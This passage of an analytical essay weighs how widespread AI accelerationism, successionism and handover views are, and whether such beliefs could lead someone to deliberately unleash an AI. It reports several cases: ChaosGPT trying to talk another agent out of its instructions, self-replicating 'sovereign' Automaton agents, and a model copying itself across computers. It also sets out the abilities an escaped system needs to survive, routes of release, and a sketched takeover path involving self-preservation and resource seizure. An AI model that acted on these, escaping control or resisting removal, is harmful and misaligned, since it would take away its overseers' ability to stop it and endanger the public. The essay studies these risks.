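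The argument also assumes that governments would lift the ban all at once. If they instead let the limit double every year from year 4, developers in the example would catch up in year 8 without a jump. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means slowing or staging development without stopping it, so it should produce a smaller overhang than a complete ban that ends suddenly.

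The argument has little historical support. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found that overhangs are uncommon. Land speed records showed a partial, temporary one, and the US Navy between the world wars may have shown something similar, but the navies of other great powers did not. A reader commented on the AI Impacts blog that AI may be different. Most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, but AI may depend mainly on compute, which other industries would keep making cheaper.

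Racing ahead would not guarantee smooth progress either. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual but still too fast for other animals to adapt. If AI has a similar threshold, small, regular increases in compute could still lead to a sudden leap.

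### Whether anyone can steer technology

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, think that limits can achieve little in the long run. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water will still reach the valley floor.

Barnett and colleagues expect AI agents that fully replace workers to outcompete tools that assist workers. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room they are in, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They think people can only choose whether to hasten this change or wait for others to bring it about.

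Their best evidence is that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Isolated societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency and tax officials, although their civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years.

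This is good evidence that stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention. It is much weaker evidence about whether governments can restrain a technology, because no government was trying to stop Hall or Bell. The Aztec example is also consistent with very long delays, since the Aztecs lacked the steel, guns and ocean-going ships that the Spanish had.

Barnett and colleagues give examples of failed restraint. Catholic monarchs could not suppress the printing press, Britain could not keep its industrial machinery from reaching other countries, and the United States failed to contain encryption software in the 1990s. They set aside the decline of nuclear power in the United States because coal and gas were easy substitutes. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, because nothing can replace them and many countries built them anyway.

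The record of restricting nuclear weapons is mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that between 15 and 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do, and South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. Treaties, inspections and American promises of protection helped keep the number low, and so did the difficulty of hiding the large plants needed to make the fuel. Training frontier AI likewise takes large data centres and specialised chips, at least for now. Biological weapons are a more discouraging example, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them but secretly ran an enormous programme.

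Barnett and colleagues call human cloning "a genuine counterexample", but reply that cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage. Their reply is fair, and it suggests that AI will be harder to restrain than cloning. Kulveit had their essay in mind when he objected that humanity could become better at acting together.

The larger problem is that Barnett and colleagues accept that barriers can delay a technology. Many advocates of caution want a delay, and Bostrom's model often favours a short one. To show that delay is bad, Barnett and colleagues point to abundance and medical cures, so they return to the argument that delay leads to deaths. They finish by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", but if engineers can make AI arrive sooner, other people can presumably delay it.

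Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, rejects their determinism but does not call for a halt. In *Technocalvinism*, he argues that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others, an approach called differential technology development.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, has turned that idea into a programme called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He proposed it in *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that delaying technology is usually very harmful, but thought AI different enough from other technologies to need special care. He also complained, in a passage that Unchained quotes, that people on both sides had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

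Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, sorts the technologies he favours into four kinds of defence:

- **Biological:** air filters, wastewater monitoring, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from open instructions.
- **Cyber:** secure hardware, and software that comes with a mathematical proof that it works as intended.
- **Information:** prediction markets, and Community Notes, the system that lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts.
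- **Physical:** equipment that helps a community to withstand disruption, such as solar panels and batteries.

He gives the example of an imagined pandemic in 2042. Air filters have already slowed the virus, and 60% of people wear masks when a pocket tester detects it and stay home if they are infected. Suppose, for illustration, that each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters halve that to 1.5 and the other precautions prevent 60% of the remaining infections, the figure falls to 0.6. Each group of cases is then smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out without anyone being forced to do anything.

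Buterin explains the difference between his view and e/acc by considering how easy defence is. He argues that if attacking is easier than defending, free access to technology leads either to constant danger or to a strongman who offers protection and never gives up power, so decentralisation needs good defences to last. E/acc trusts markets to choose what to build, but Buterin thinks they will often neglect defensive technology because it also protects people who don't pay for it, as clean air does for everyone in a building. He therefore wants new ways to fund it. Some investors are still interested. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin on its podcast, advertised a start-up programme for defensive technologies whose organisers could invest $250,000 in each company.

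The objection Buterin finds most compelling comes from people who work on AI safety. They argue that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence follows three years later, there is no time to rebuild the world's software and ventilation. Speeding up good technologies would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow the dangerous ones. His 2023 essay said little about this beyond a vague appeal not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

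His later answer begins with liability, first for users, but also for developers and the companies that offer AI as a service. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to do catastrophic harm, which would give everyone a reason to secure their computers. He prefers liability to detailed rules because rules go out of date. SB 1047, a proposed Californian law, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an excellent model for about $6 million.

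If liability were not enough, Buterin would support a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Every industrial AI chip would need new digital signatures from three international bodies each week to keep running. The signatures would work for all such chips or for none, so no government could exempt its own army. He accepts that this would only gain time, since within five years a laptop can probably do what a supercomputer does today. The pause could also create an overhang of its own, because if factories kept making chips, all of them would start working when the signatures resumed.

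Accelerationists also have good reasons to object. Any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, and so much central power conflicts with a philosophy of decentralisation. Verdon's argument about planners applies too, because somebody has to decide which technologies count as defensive, and many can be used for either attack or defence. An AI that finds security flaws so that programmers can fix them could find the same flaws for a thief. Buterin's clearest examples, such as air filters, avoid this problem because they are almost useless as weapons, but advanced AI is much harder to classify.

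## How common these views are

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2023 that accelerationist sentiment was "alarmingly common" among leading AI researchers and technology leaders. They quoted remarks from Larry Page, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton, which show that some leading figures in the field support AI succession, but not how many others do. Many people who want faster AI development would reject succession.

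Several of the surveys discussed below cover parts of accelerationism, but none covers the full position, which combines support for developing AI as fast as possible with opposition to restrictions.

### What researchers tell surveys

The closest match is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which surveyed 111 AI experts. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and roughly a tenth replied. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

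| Statement | Share agreeing | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
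| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The 43% who thought the risks were overstated are not all accelerationists. Since 77% of the sample thought researchers should be concerned, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. They presumably meant that the danger is real but exaggerated in headlines. Others may have thought AGI too distant to matter, which is a reason to ignore the debate rather than take a side.

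The statement about safety work is closer to an accelerationist complaint, and industry respondents rejected it most firmly. But it combines two claims, so someone who thinks safety work slows progress but is well worth the delay would probably disagree with it. The 17% may therefore leave out many people who see a trade-off.

Field also asked when people should build AGI. The four answers ranged from "never" to developing more powerful systems "as fast as possible", and the latter is almost exactly the first half of the definition of accelerationism. Field found little consensus within or between the professional groups. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while industry professionals' answers varied more, "with 36 preferring rapid development". Field doesn't give a unit for the 36. It can't be a number of people, because only about a sixth of the sample, at most 18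 people, worked in industry. If it is a percentage, it represents about six people.

People who wanted AGI soon also tended to think that they could switch off a misbehaving system. Their average rating was 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI. So wanting AGI soon seems to go with believing that AI is controllable, and nothing in these answers suggests that people who want to hurry are willing to sacrifice humanity. Field suspects that some of the doubt about risk comes from not knowing the research, since the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with its concepts. That may be right, but the link was weak. Familiarity with one central concept correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

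The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 111 people would leave the 43% uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Some of the answers are probably also out of date. Only 27% thought that existing methods could produce AGI, and the advances of 2026 have made that harder to doubt.

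Interviews give a better sense of what people close to the work believe. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier companies, so at least six of those 11 were among the 20. Some of these companies are trying to automate AI research, so a person can help speed up AI while regarding the result as dangerous.

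The 25 interviewees were split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when an AI crosses them. Almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent. Some feared that particular remedies would do more harm than the problem, so opposing a red line does not make someone an accelerationist. The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalised to the whole field, because Field and colleagues looked for people who had published on self-improving AI or who were recommended as having thought deeply about it.

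The largest survey to ask about the speed of AI progress is now mainly of historical interest. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. One question asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and they disagreed about whether faster or slower would be better. Those who answered "faster" meant faster than in 2023, and may think today's pace is fast enough. The question did not cover restrictions, and no later survey appears to have repeated it.

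Petitions are another source of evidence, though they can't give a percentage either. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed the July 2026 petition for pacing tools, which would be strange if nearly all their colleagues were accelerationists. But the open letter on open-weight models shows that many in industry oppose limits on spreading AI, including companies that have never endorsed maximum speed.

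A large minority of researchers think the danger from AI is exaggerated, and an unknown but probably smaller share want AI developed as fast as possible. "Alarmingly common" is therefore too strong a description of accelerationism, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, among researchers in general.

### How many want AI to succeed humanity

None of these surveys measures support for successionism. The nearest evidence is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about AI that could feel and perceive. Only 17% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, and 59% disagreed. Two-thirds opposed a government ban. On regulation, 41% thought governments should regulate such systems now and 40% disagreed, but 78% disagreed that governments should never regulate them. Each researcher saw a random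 half of the governance statements, so each figure is based on roughly 290 answers.

Being willing to build a conscious AI is very different from wanting it to replace humanity. Dreksler and colleagues also asked what rights an AI should have if people were confident that it was conscious. Autonomy and political rights such as voting were among the least supported. Researchers who would not let a conscious AI vote are unlikely to want it to replace humans.

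The rest of the evidence is journalism and personal impression. A Wall Street Journal essay in October 2025 described successionism as niche but influential. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls it "not a fringe view". Samuel had attended an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025, along with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI and people from think tanks that help to shape US policy on AI. One researcher at a major AI company told her cheerfully that he would accept human extinction "on the cosmic level", because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

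Samuel's report shows that some people inside leading companies hold the view and will defend it in private. It can't show how many do, because an event about building a "worthy successor" would attract people who liked the idea. Even so, some guests disagreed. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to argue that AI should remain a tool, and others wanted to enhance human beings rather than replace them. The organiser, Daniel Faggella, told Carson that he was "in probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". If Faggella was even roughly right, the view is rare outside that room.

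Ruxandra Teslo, the critic of handover, formed a similar impression in San Francisco. She had overheard people say that it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but she wrote that successionism "doesn't seem like a popular or common position". She had been in the city for only three weeks, so her judgement deserves limited weight. But she had no motive to play the view down, because her essay warned about where the people building AI are heading.

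### How many support handover

Handover, in which humans survive but give an AI lasting control, seems to have many more supporters. Connor Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours it, with a higher share inside AI companies. Teslo's essay draws on conversations, so the range is best read as an informed guess. Williams considers the view mainstream among effective altruists, and *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has become too open to handing the future to AI.

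Even if Teslo's estimate is right, it is weak evidence that accelerationism is common. The AI safety community includes many of the people who most want AI to slow down. Some of them support handover because they expect superintelligence to arrive whatever they do and want it to be benevolent.

Estimates of this kind also tend to mix people who want handover with people who merely expect it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls the expectation a "silent consensus". He described it in a Harvard lecture in October 2026 and then in an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which he presented as his own view and not his employer's. The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) that he told the audience people share an intuition that the outcome is inevitable,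 not a belief that it is good, and urged his listeners to reject the consensus. A count of everyone who expects AI to take charge would therefore include some of the strongest opponents of that future.

The question became a public dispute on 25 November 2026, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing unnamed sources, Mills reported that people at Anthropic commonly think humans should let superintelligent AI make some of their decisions. This description is vague, since a passenger in a self-driving car also lets a machine make some decisions. Mills later described a more specific consensus "among some employees" that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority. Anthropic replied that Dario Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine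 human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he argued the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. He distinguished government by AI from letting AI do particular jobs with less supervision, such as driving, designing cancer drugs and writing software. He also thought society might need to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

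The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Mills had collected several of his remarks, including a February 2026 statement that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" and a 2024 prediction that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans. These fit his distinction reasonably well, because a hospital can let an AI read its scans and still answer to an elected government.

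A passage in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" fits less well. It imagines an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. However, he offered this as one possibility, added that the AI's judgements could derive from human values, and has said elsewhere that people should stay in charge of many things even where they would decide worse than AI. He has shown a lot of enthusiasm for delegating work to AI, but there is little evidence that he wants to be ruled by it. None of this shows what his employees think, so Mills's sources could be right about them even if Amodei is right about himself.

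Public statements from these companies are a poor guide to private belief, because everyone in the dispute had a stake in it. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, two of the executives who defended human control, both compete with Anthropic. Amodei accused his rivals of posturing, since their products automate tasks just as much as his. But he also had reason to deny the charge, because handover is extremely unpopular with the public, according to Williams. Mills found AI leaders who were privately annoyed by such talk because they feared it would feed a political backlash.

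### Labels, jokes and working beliefs

Much of the evidence about technology leaders' views comes from their online posts. Samuel notes that Garry Tan put "e/acc" in his social media profile and that Altman wrote to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". Both are weak evidence for her claim that powerful people now support accelerationism. A label in a profile can express general enthusiasm for technology, as it seems to for Tan, a self-described moderate. Altman's line is a joking boast, and in November 2026 he said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

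A working belief is one that affects a person's decisions, such as when to release a model, which start-ups to fund or whether to oppose a law. By that standard, Tan's investment in Verdon's company is better evidence of his beliefs than his profile is, though an investor may simply like the company's chips. The researcher who accepted extinction "on the cosmic level" may still test models as carefully as anyone else. Conversely, someone who has never used the label may lobby against every proposed restriction because it would hurt their business.

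A view's influence depends on who holds it as well as how many people do. A survey counts each researcher once, but the head of a company can decide what thousands of researchers work on, and Tan's organisation chooses which founders get money and advice. Two-thirds of Field's respondents were academics, and none of these surveys reports separately on chief executives or investors. The claim by Hendrycks and colleagues is therefore easier to defend for technology leaders than for researchers, because a few openly accelerationist investors control a great deal of money. A common view can also have little effect if people don't hold it strongly. Although 77% of Field's respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, only 21% knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation.

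Accelerationist behaviour can also spread among people who don't hold accelerationist beliefs. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, observed that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that organisations end up speeding up the arrival of advanced AI whatever their original goal. Teslo said that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. These people would count as accelerationists if judged by their work, but they might well ask for a slower pace in a survey.

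## Whether the ideology could lead someone to unleash a powerful system

Hendrycks and colleagues cared how common accelerationism is because they thought it might lead somebody to release a dangerous AI on purpose. Deliberate unleashing means intentionally letting a powerful AI system act or spread without human control. Their argument fills only a few paragraphs of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Set out as premises, it runs:

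1. **Dangerous goals.** An AI agent acts on its own, and people can give it a dangerous goal or leave it with one.
2. **Willing people.** Some individuals or groups would want such an agent to run free.
3. **An ideological motive.** Accelerationism could be one of their reasons.
4. **Harm without orders.** A capable agent, once free, could cause mass destruction even if nobody had told it to hurt anyone.

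If these premises are right, an idealist could cause the same disaster as a terrorist. The argument depends on the premise that a system could cause harm without being ordered to. Otherwise, only people who wanted mass death would be dangerous, and very few accelerationists want that.

### ChaosGPT and Automaton

In April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, someone used an open-source program called Auto-GPT to create ChaosGPT, the example that Hendrycks and colleagues discuss. Auto-GPT let a language model break a goal into steps and carry them out using the internet. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), the user told ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, and set it to keep running until it succeeded.

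The Decoder called ChaosGPT "the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI" in a headline, but its total effect on the world was two tweets to an account with 19 followers. ChaosGPT began by Googling the most destructive weapons. It found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and planned to tweet about it to attract followers interested in such weapons. It then enlisted a second AI agent to do more research, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to talk the agent out of its instructions, failed, and went back to Googling.

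Hendrycks and colleagues attribute ChaosGPT's failure to its inability to make good long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread, and they treat the episode as a warning about more capable successors. It does show that people can give agents dangerous goals, and that someone will do so very soon after a new tool appears, if only for fun. But the user specified the destructive goal, so ChaosGPT is not an example of an AI trying to cause harm without being told to. Nothing in the reports suggests that the user wanted to speed up AI or hoped that machines would inherit the Earth.

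A project called Automaton fits the argument more closely. COAI Research's *Position*, a critical analysis, quotes its makers' description of a "self-replicating, sovereign AI agent with write access to the real world". Each agent has to earn money to pay for the computer it runs on, and stops when it can't. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with the project's creator, reports that thousands of agents were already running in February 2026, and that they used up $1,000 in server credits within minutes as they competed to make money. Wen argued that building autonomous AI in the open is safer than building it behind closed doors.

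Automaton makes it hard to deny that some people want AI agents to operate free of human control. It is a poor test of whether such agents would cause mass harm, because Automaton's agents depend on rented servers and spend their time trying to pay the rent. These agents are also unusual. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), by researchers in Singapore and Berkeley who study agents of this type, notes that people still think of most agents as programs that a user launches to pursue the user's goals.

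### Which accelerationists would have a motive

Hendrycks and colleagues define accelerationism as wanting maximum speed and opposing restrictions, but they illustrate it with remarks by Page, Schmidhuber and Sutton about AI as humanity's successor. Wanting to develop AI quickly does not imply wanting to give up control of it. A company can build AI as fast as possible and keep it under tight control, and it has a commercial reason to do so, because customers will not pay for a system that ignores their instructions.

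Later writers have mostly described the motive differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) cites Hendrycks and colleagues but attributes the motive to people who would like superintelligent entities to replace humanity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the belief that reducing human control over AI is desirable, and adds that there is significant uncertainty about how common such motives are. Hendrycks's later paper with Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), still warns that one individual could cause a loss of control by unleashing an agent, but its discussion of unleashed agents does not mention accelerationism.

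The four arguments for acceleration differ greatly in how far they could lead someone to unleash a powerful system. The argument about the danger of restriction gives someone a reason to publish or leak a model. An employee who believed that a government was about to use AI to stay in power permanently might see a leak as resistance. Wen's defence of Automaton is a milder version of this idea. But the argument's purpose is to let many people control AI, and a system that nobody controls would not achieve that. The danger is that other people decide what to do with a leaked model, and some of them may have quite different purposes.

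The argument that delay costs lives gives someone a reason to launch a system too early. In Bostrom's simplest model, superintelligence raises life expectancy to 1,400 years, so a person with five years left to live should accept any risk below 99.6% that launching it kills everyone. Such a person might be very reckless, but they want a cure, and an AI out of human control is unlikely to provide one. They therefore have strong reason to launch only a system they believe will help them, though they may believe this on weak evidence.

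The argument from physics and markets can be used either to support or to oppose unleashing a powerful system. If adaptation always finds better answers than planners do, human control over AI looks like a form of central planning, and removing it would let the fittest system win. But Verdon values variety and wants no single system to dominate. An AI that took over the world would end competition much more thoroughly than any regulator could, so a consistent follower of his politics should fear a takeover.

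Only the argument for succession can make the loss of human control a goal in itself, but most versions of it come with conditions. Shiller's argument requires that existing people suffer little, and Faggella wants to know that the successor is conscious. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, while others hold more extreme positions. It cites Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion worshipping an AI-based god, as an extreme example, though worshipping an AI does not commit anyone to releasing a dangerous one.

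Accelerationism gives someone a complete motive to unleash a powerful system only if they believe that any sufficiently intelligent system deserves to take over, whatever its goals. Such people are probably a small minority of accelerationists, though no survey has counted them.

### Why a small minority could be enough

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a few European rabbits into Australia, expecting them to provide some hunting and do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not, and their restraint made no difference once Austin acted.

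Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many parties can take an action alone, the party that judges it most favourably will tend to take it, even if nearly everyone else thinks it a mistake. Suppose that N people could each release a system, and that each has a probability p of wrongly deciding to do so. The probability that a given person holds back is 1 − p, so if they decide independently, the probability that at least one of them acts is:

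P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person able to release a powerful system has a 2% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 2% with one person, about 10% with five, and about 64% with fifty. The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure.

Bostrom and colleagues' model assumes that everyone cares about the common good and is as likely to underestimate the value of an action as to overestimate it. An ideology would add a bias to these random errors. The errors follow a bell curve, so a person has a 2% chance of acting when the action's true value is about two standard deviations of the error below zero. If accelerationism raised one person's estimate by one standard deviation, that person's chance of acting would rise from 2% to about 15%. In a group of five, the chance that someone acts would rise from 10% to about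 21%, even if the ideology had no effect on the other four.

The formula exaggerates the risk when people do not decide independently. If fifty researchers read the same test results and always reach the same conclusion, the chance of release is 2%, the same as for one researcher. If they work in five independent laboratories and always agree with their own colleagues, it is about 10%. But agreement gives no protection when everyone is wrong, and people at a company that hires for enthusiasm about AI may all make the same mistake.

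Requiring consent greatly reduces the risk. Suppose each of the fifty needs the approval of one particular colleague, who would independently agree 2% of the time. Each pair then has a 0.04% chance of acting, and the chance that at least one of the fifty acts falls from 64% to about 2%.

But colleagues under the same pressure may not judge independently. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a Soviet submarine during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis that could fire its nuclear torpedo only if the captain and the political officer both consented. US warships were dropping depth charges, the temperature on board had reached 140°F in places, and the crew did not know whether war had begun. Both men consented. They would have fired the torpedo if the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, had not happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it.

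Consent rules can also block good decisions. If five people must all approve a beneficial release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the release fails 41% of the time. Accelerationists often complain about such vetoes, which Bostrom and colleagues regard as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. They suggest that a majority vote can often avoid both errors because it follows the middle opinion instead of the most extreme one.

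Some people doubt that the curse is much of a problem. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action in general. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar objection themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong. They reply that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a little more unilateralism. For AI, a better reply is that a mistaken release of a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it, whereas a country can survive a mistaken leak about a war.

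Another forum post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, points out that the curse doesn't afflict every group of people who can act alone, because people who know about it can allow for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a person who is the only one able to act should do so whenever they estimate the action's value to be above zero, but if four people could act, each should wait until their estimate is one standard deviation above zero. This is good advice for someone who is honestly unsure, but it would not restrain an accelerationist who thinks that colleagues hold back out of cowardice, or a successionist, who may agree with those colleagues about what will happen but welcome it.

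### Three routes

The number of people who could unleash a powerful system depends on how they would get hold of one.

| Route | Access needed | Capability needed | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader's decision | Authority over a company's best models | A system that can act for long periods without supervision | Staff, directors and governments |
| An insider's act | The model's weights, or power to loosen the limits on a running system | The same, and computers able to run any stolen copy | Security, monitoring and rules that require a second person |
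| An outsider with an open-weight model | None, since anyone can download it | A published model that can keep itself going on little money | Weaker systems, and defenders who have better ones |

All three routes need a system that can survive without the cooperation of society at large. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) divides survival into four abilities: obtaining its own weights, copying itself to other computers, getting money or computing power, and keeping its access when people try to remove it. A human accomplice makes survival easier because the system does not have to escape first.

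In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems could not do all this. Agents failed on longer tasks, and models could not reliably get past cloud companies' identity checks. But the report also noted that the length of the tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would nearly triple by December. In May, according to The Slop News' *AI can hack computers and clone itself*, the safety organisation Palisade Research watched a fairly small open-weight model copy itself across computers in four countries after a single instruction. Copying is only one of the four abilities, and the researchers were able to stop the experiment, so it does not show that a model could survive a determined effort to remove it. But it does mean the February judgement was too old to rely on by the end of the year.

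The AI agent incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 were failures of control. DW reported one of them, a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face that OpenAI traced to its own models. Nobody is known to have released the agents in these incidents for ideological reasons.

**Leaders.** Only a handful of people run frontier companies, so N is small, but they control the most capable systems. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident involved a model more capable than any it had released. Leaders are also self-selected. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think an initiative is harmful may never develop the ability to carry it out, which leaves the decision to those who favor it. Someone who believed superintelligence would be a disaster would be unlikely to spend years trying to build it.

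A leader could also unleash a system gradually by removing human approval from one task after another. This could look like ordinary business, and even the leader might not think of it as unleashing the system. But a company head who wanted to set an AI free for its own sake would need help from many employees, any of whom could refuse or alert the authorities. No leader of a major company is known to want this, and several publicly defended human control in November 2026. Competition is a much more plausible reason for a leader to launch an unsafe system.

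Some people sympathetic to succession work at frontier companies. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed an employee, Michael Druggan, over posts about AI philosophy, according to Tech Issues Today (2025). Druggan identified with the "worthy successor" movement but wrote that nobody in it was anti-human, and there is no suggestion that he tried to release anything. xAI knew about his views because he posted them, but an employee with more extreme views and a plan to act on them would presumably keep quiet.

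Security at these companies is imperfect. In April 2026 a group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, partly because one member had done contract work evaluating the company's models. TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* reports that the breach took insider knowledge and a lucky guess, and that the group did not steal the model. That matters because Anthropic can cut off people who only use a model, but not a thief who has its weights. Stealing the weights is harder, and running a model of that size takes a lot of expensive hardware.

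**Outsiders.** For open-weight models, N is enormous. If a million people could run a capable model as a free agent, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 63%. It is therefore safest to assume that somebody will try, and to ask what the model could do. With models like Kimi K3, outsiders are not far behind the frontier companies, but defenders usually have better systems and many more computers.

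Most of those outsiders would probably have no ideology. In a forum scenario based on *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, self-copying agents start spreading in mid-2026 after capable open models are released. Of these agents, 70% exist to make money, 20% to wage cyberwarfare, 3% to destroy things, and the rest for miscellaneous purposes. These figures are invented, but Automaton fits the largest group.

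### What a free system would do

Bengio and colleagues give the main reason to expect that an AI could do harm nobody ordered. An agent can usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that is, by staying in operation and gaining resources, so it may resist people who try to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how an uncontrolled AI might steal money online, copy itself to scattered data centres, take over robots and use biological weapons to disable humanity, after which there "may be no wrestling back control".

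In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that AI could cause human extinction but object to treating this as one step. The system would first have to do something harmful, then the harm would have to spread, people would have to fail to stop it, and the survivors would have to be unable to recover. Each stage needs its own evidence, so showing that an AI can do serious damage does not show that it can cause extinction. They also deny that every capable AI must seek power, since whether one does depends on the system and the limits around it.

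An accelerationist could add that most AI would be working for banks, governments, software companies and others, which they could use to defend against a free one. This is a good answer if the free system is one of many with similar abilities, but not if it is far ahead of the rest or if attack is much easier than defence, as it may be with engineered diseases. A release by a leader or an insider is less likely than one by an outsider, but it would be more dangerous because the system could be better than anything the defenders had.

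### Other motives

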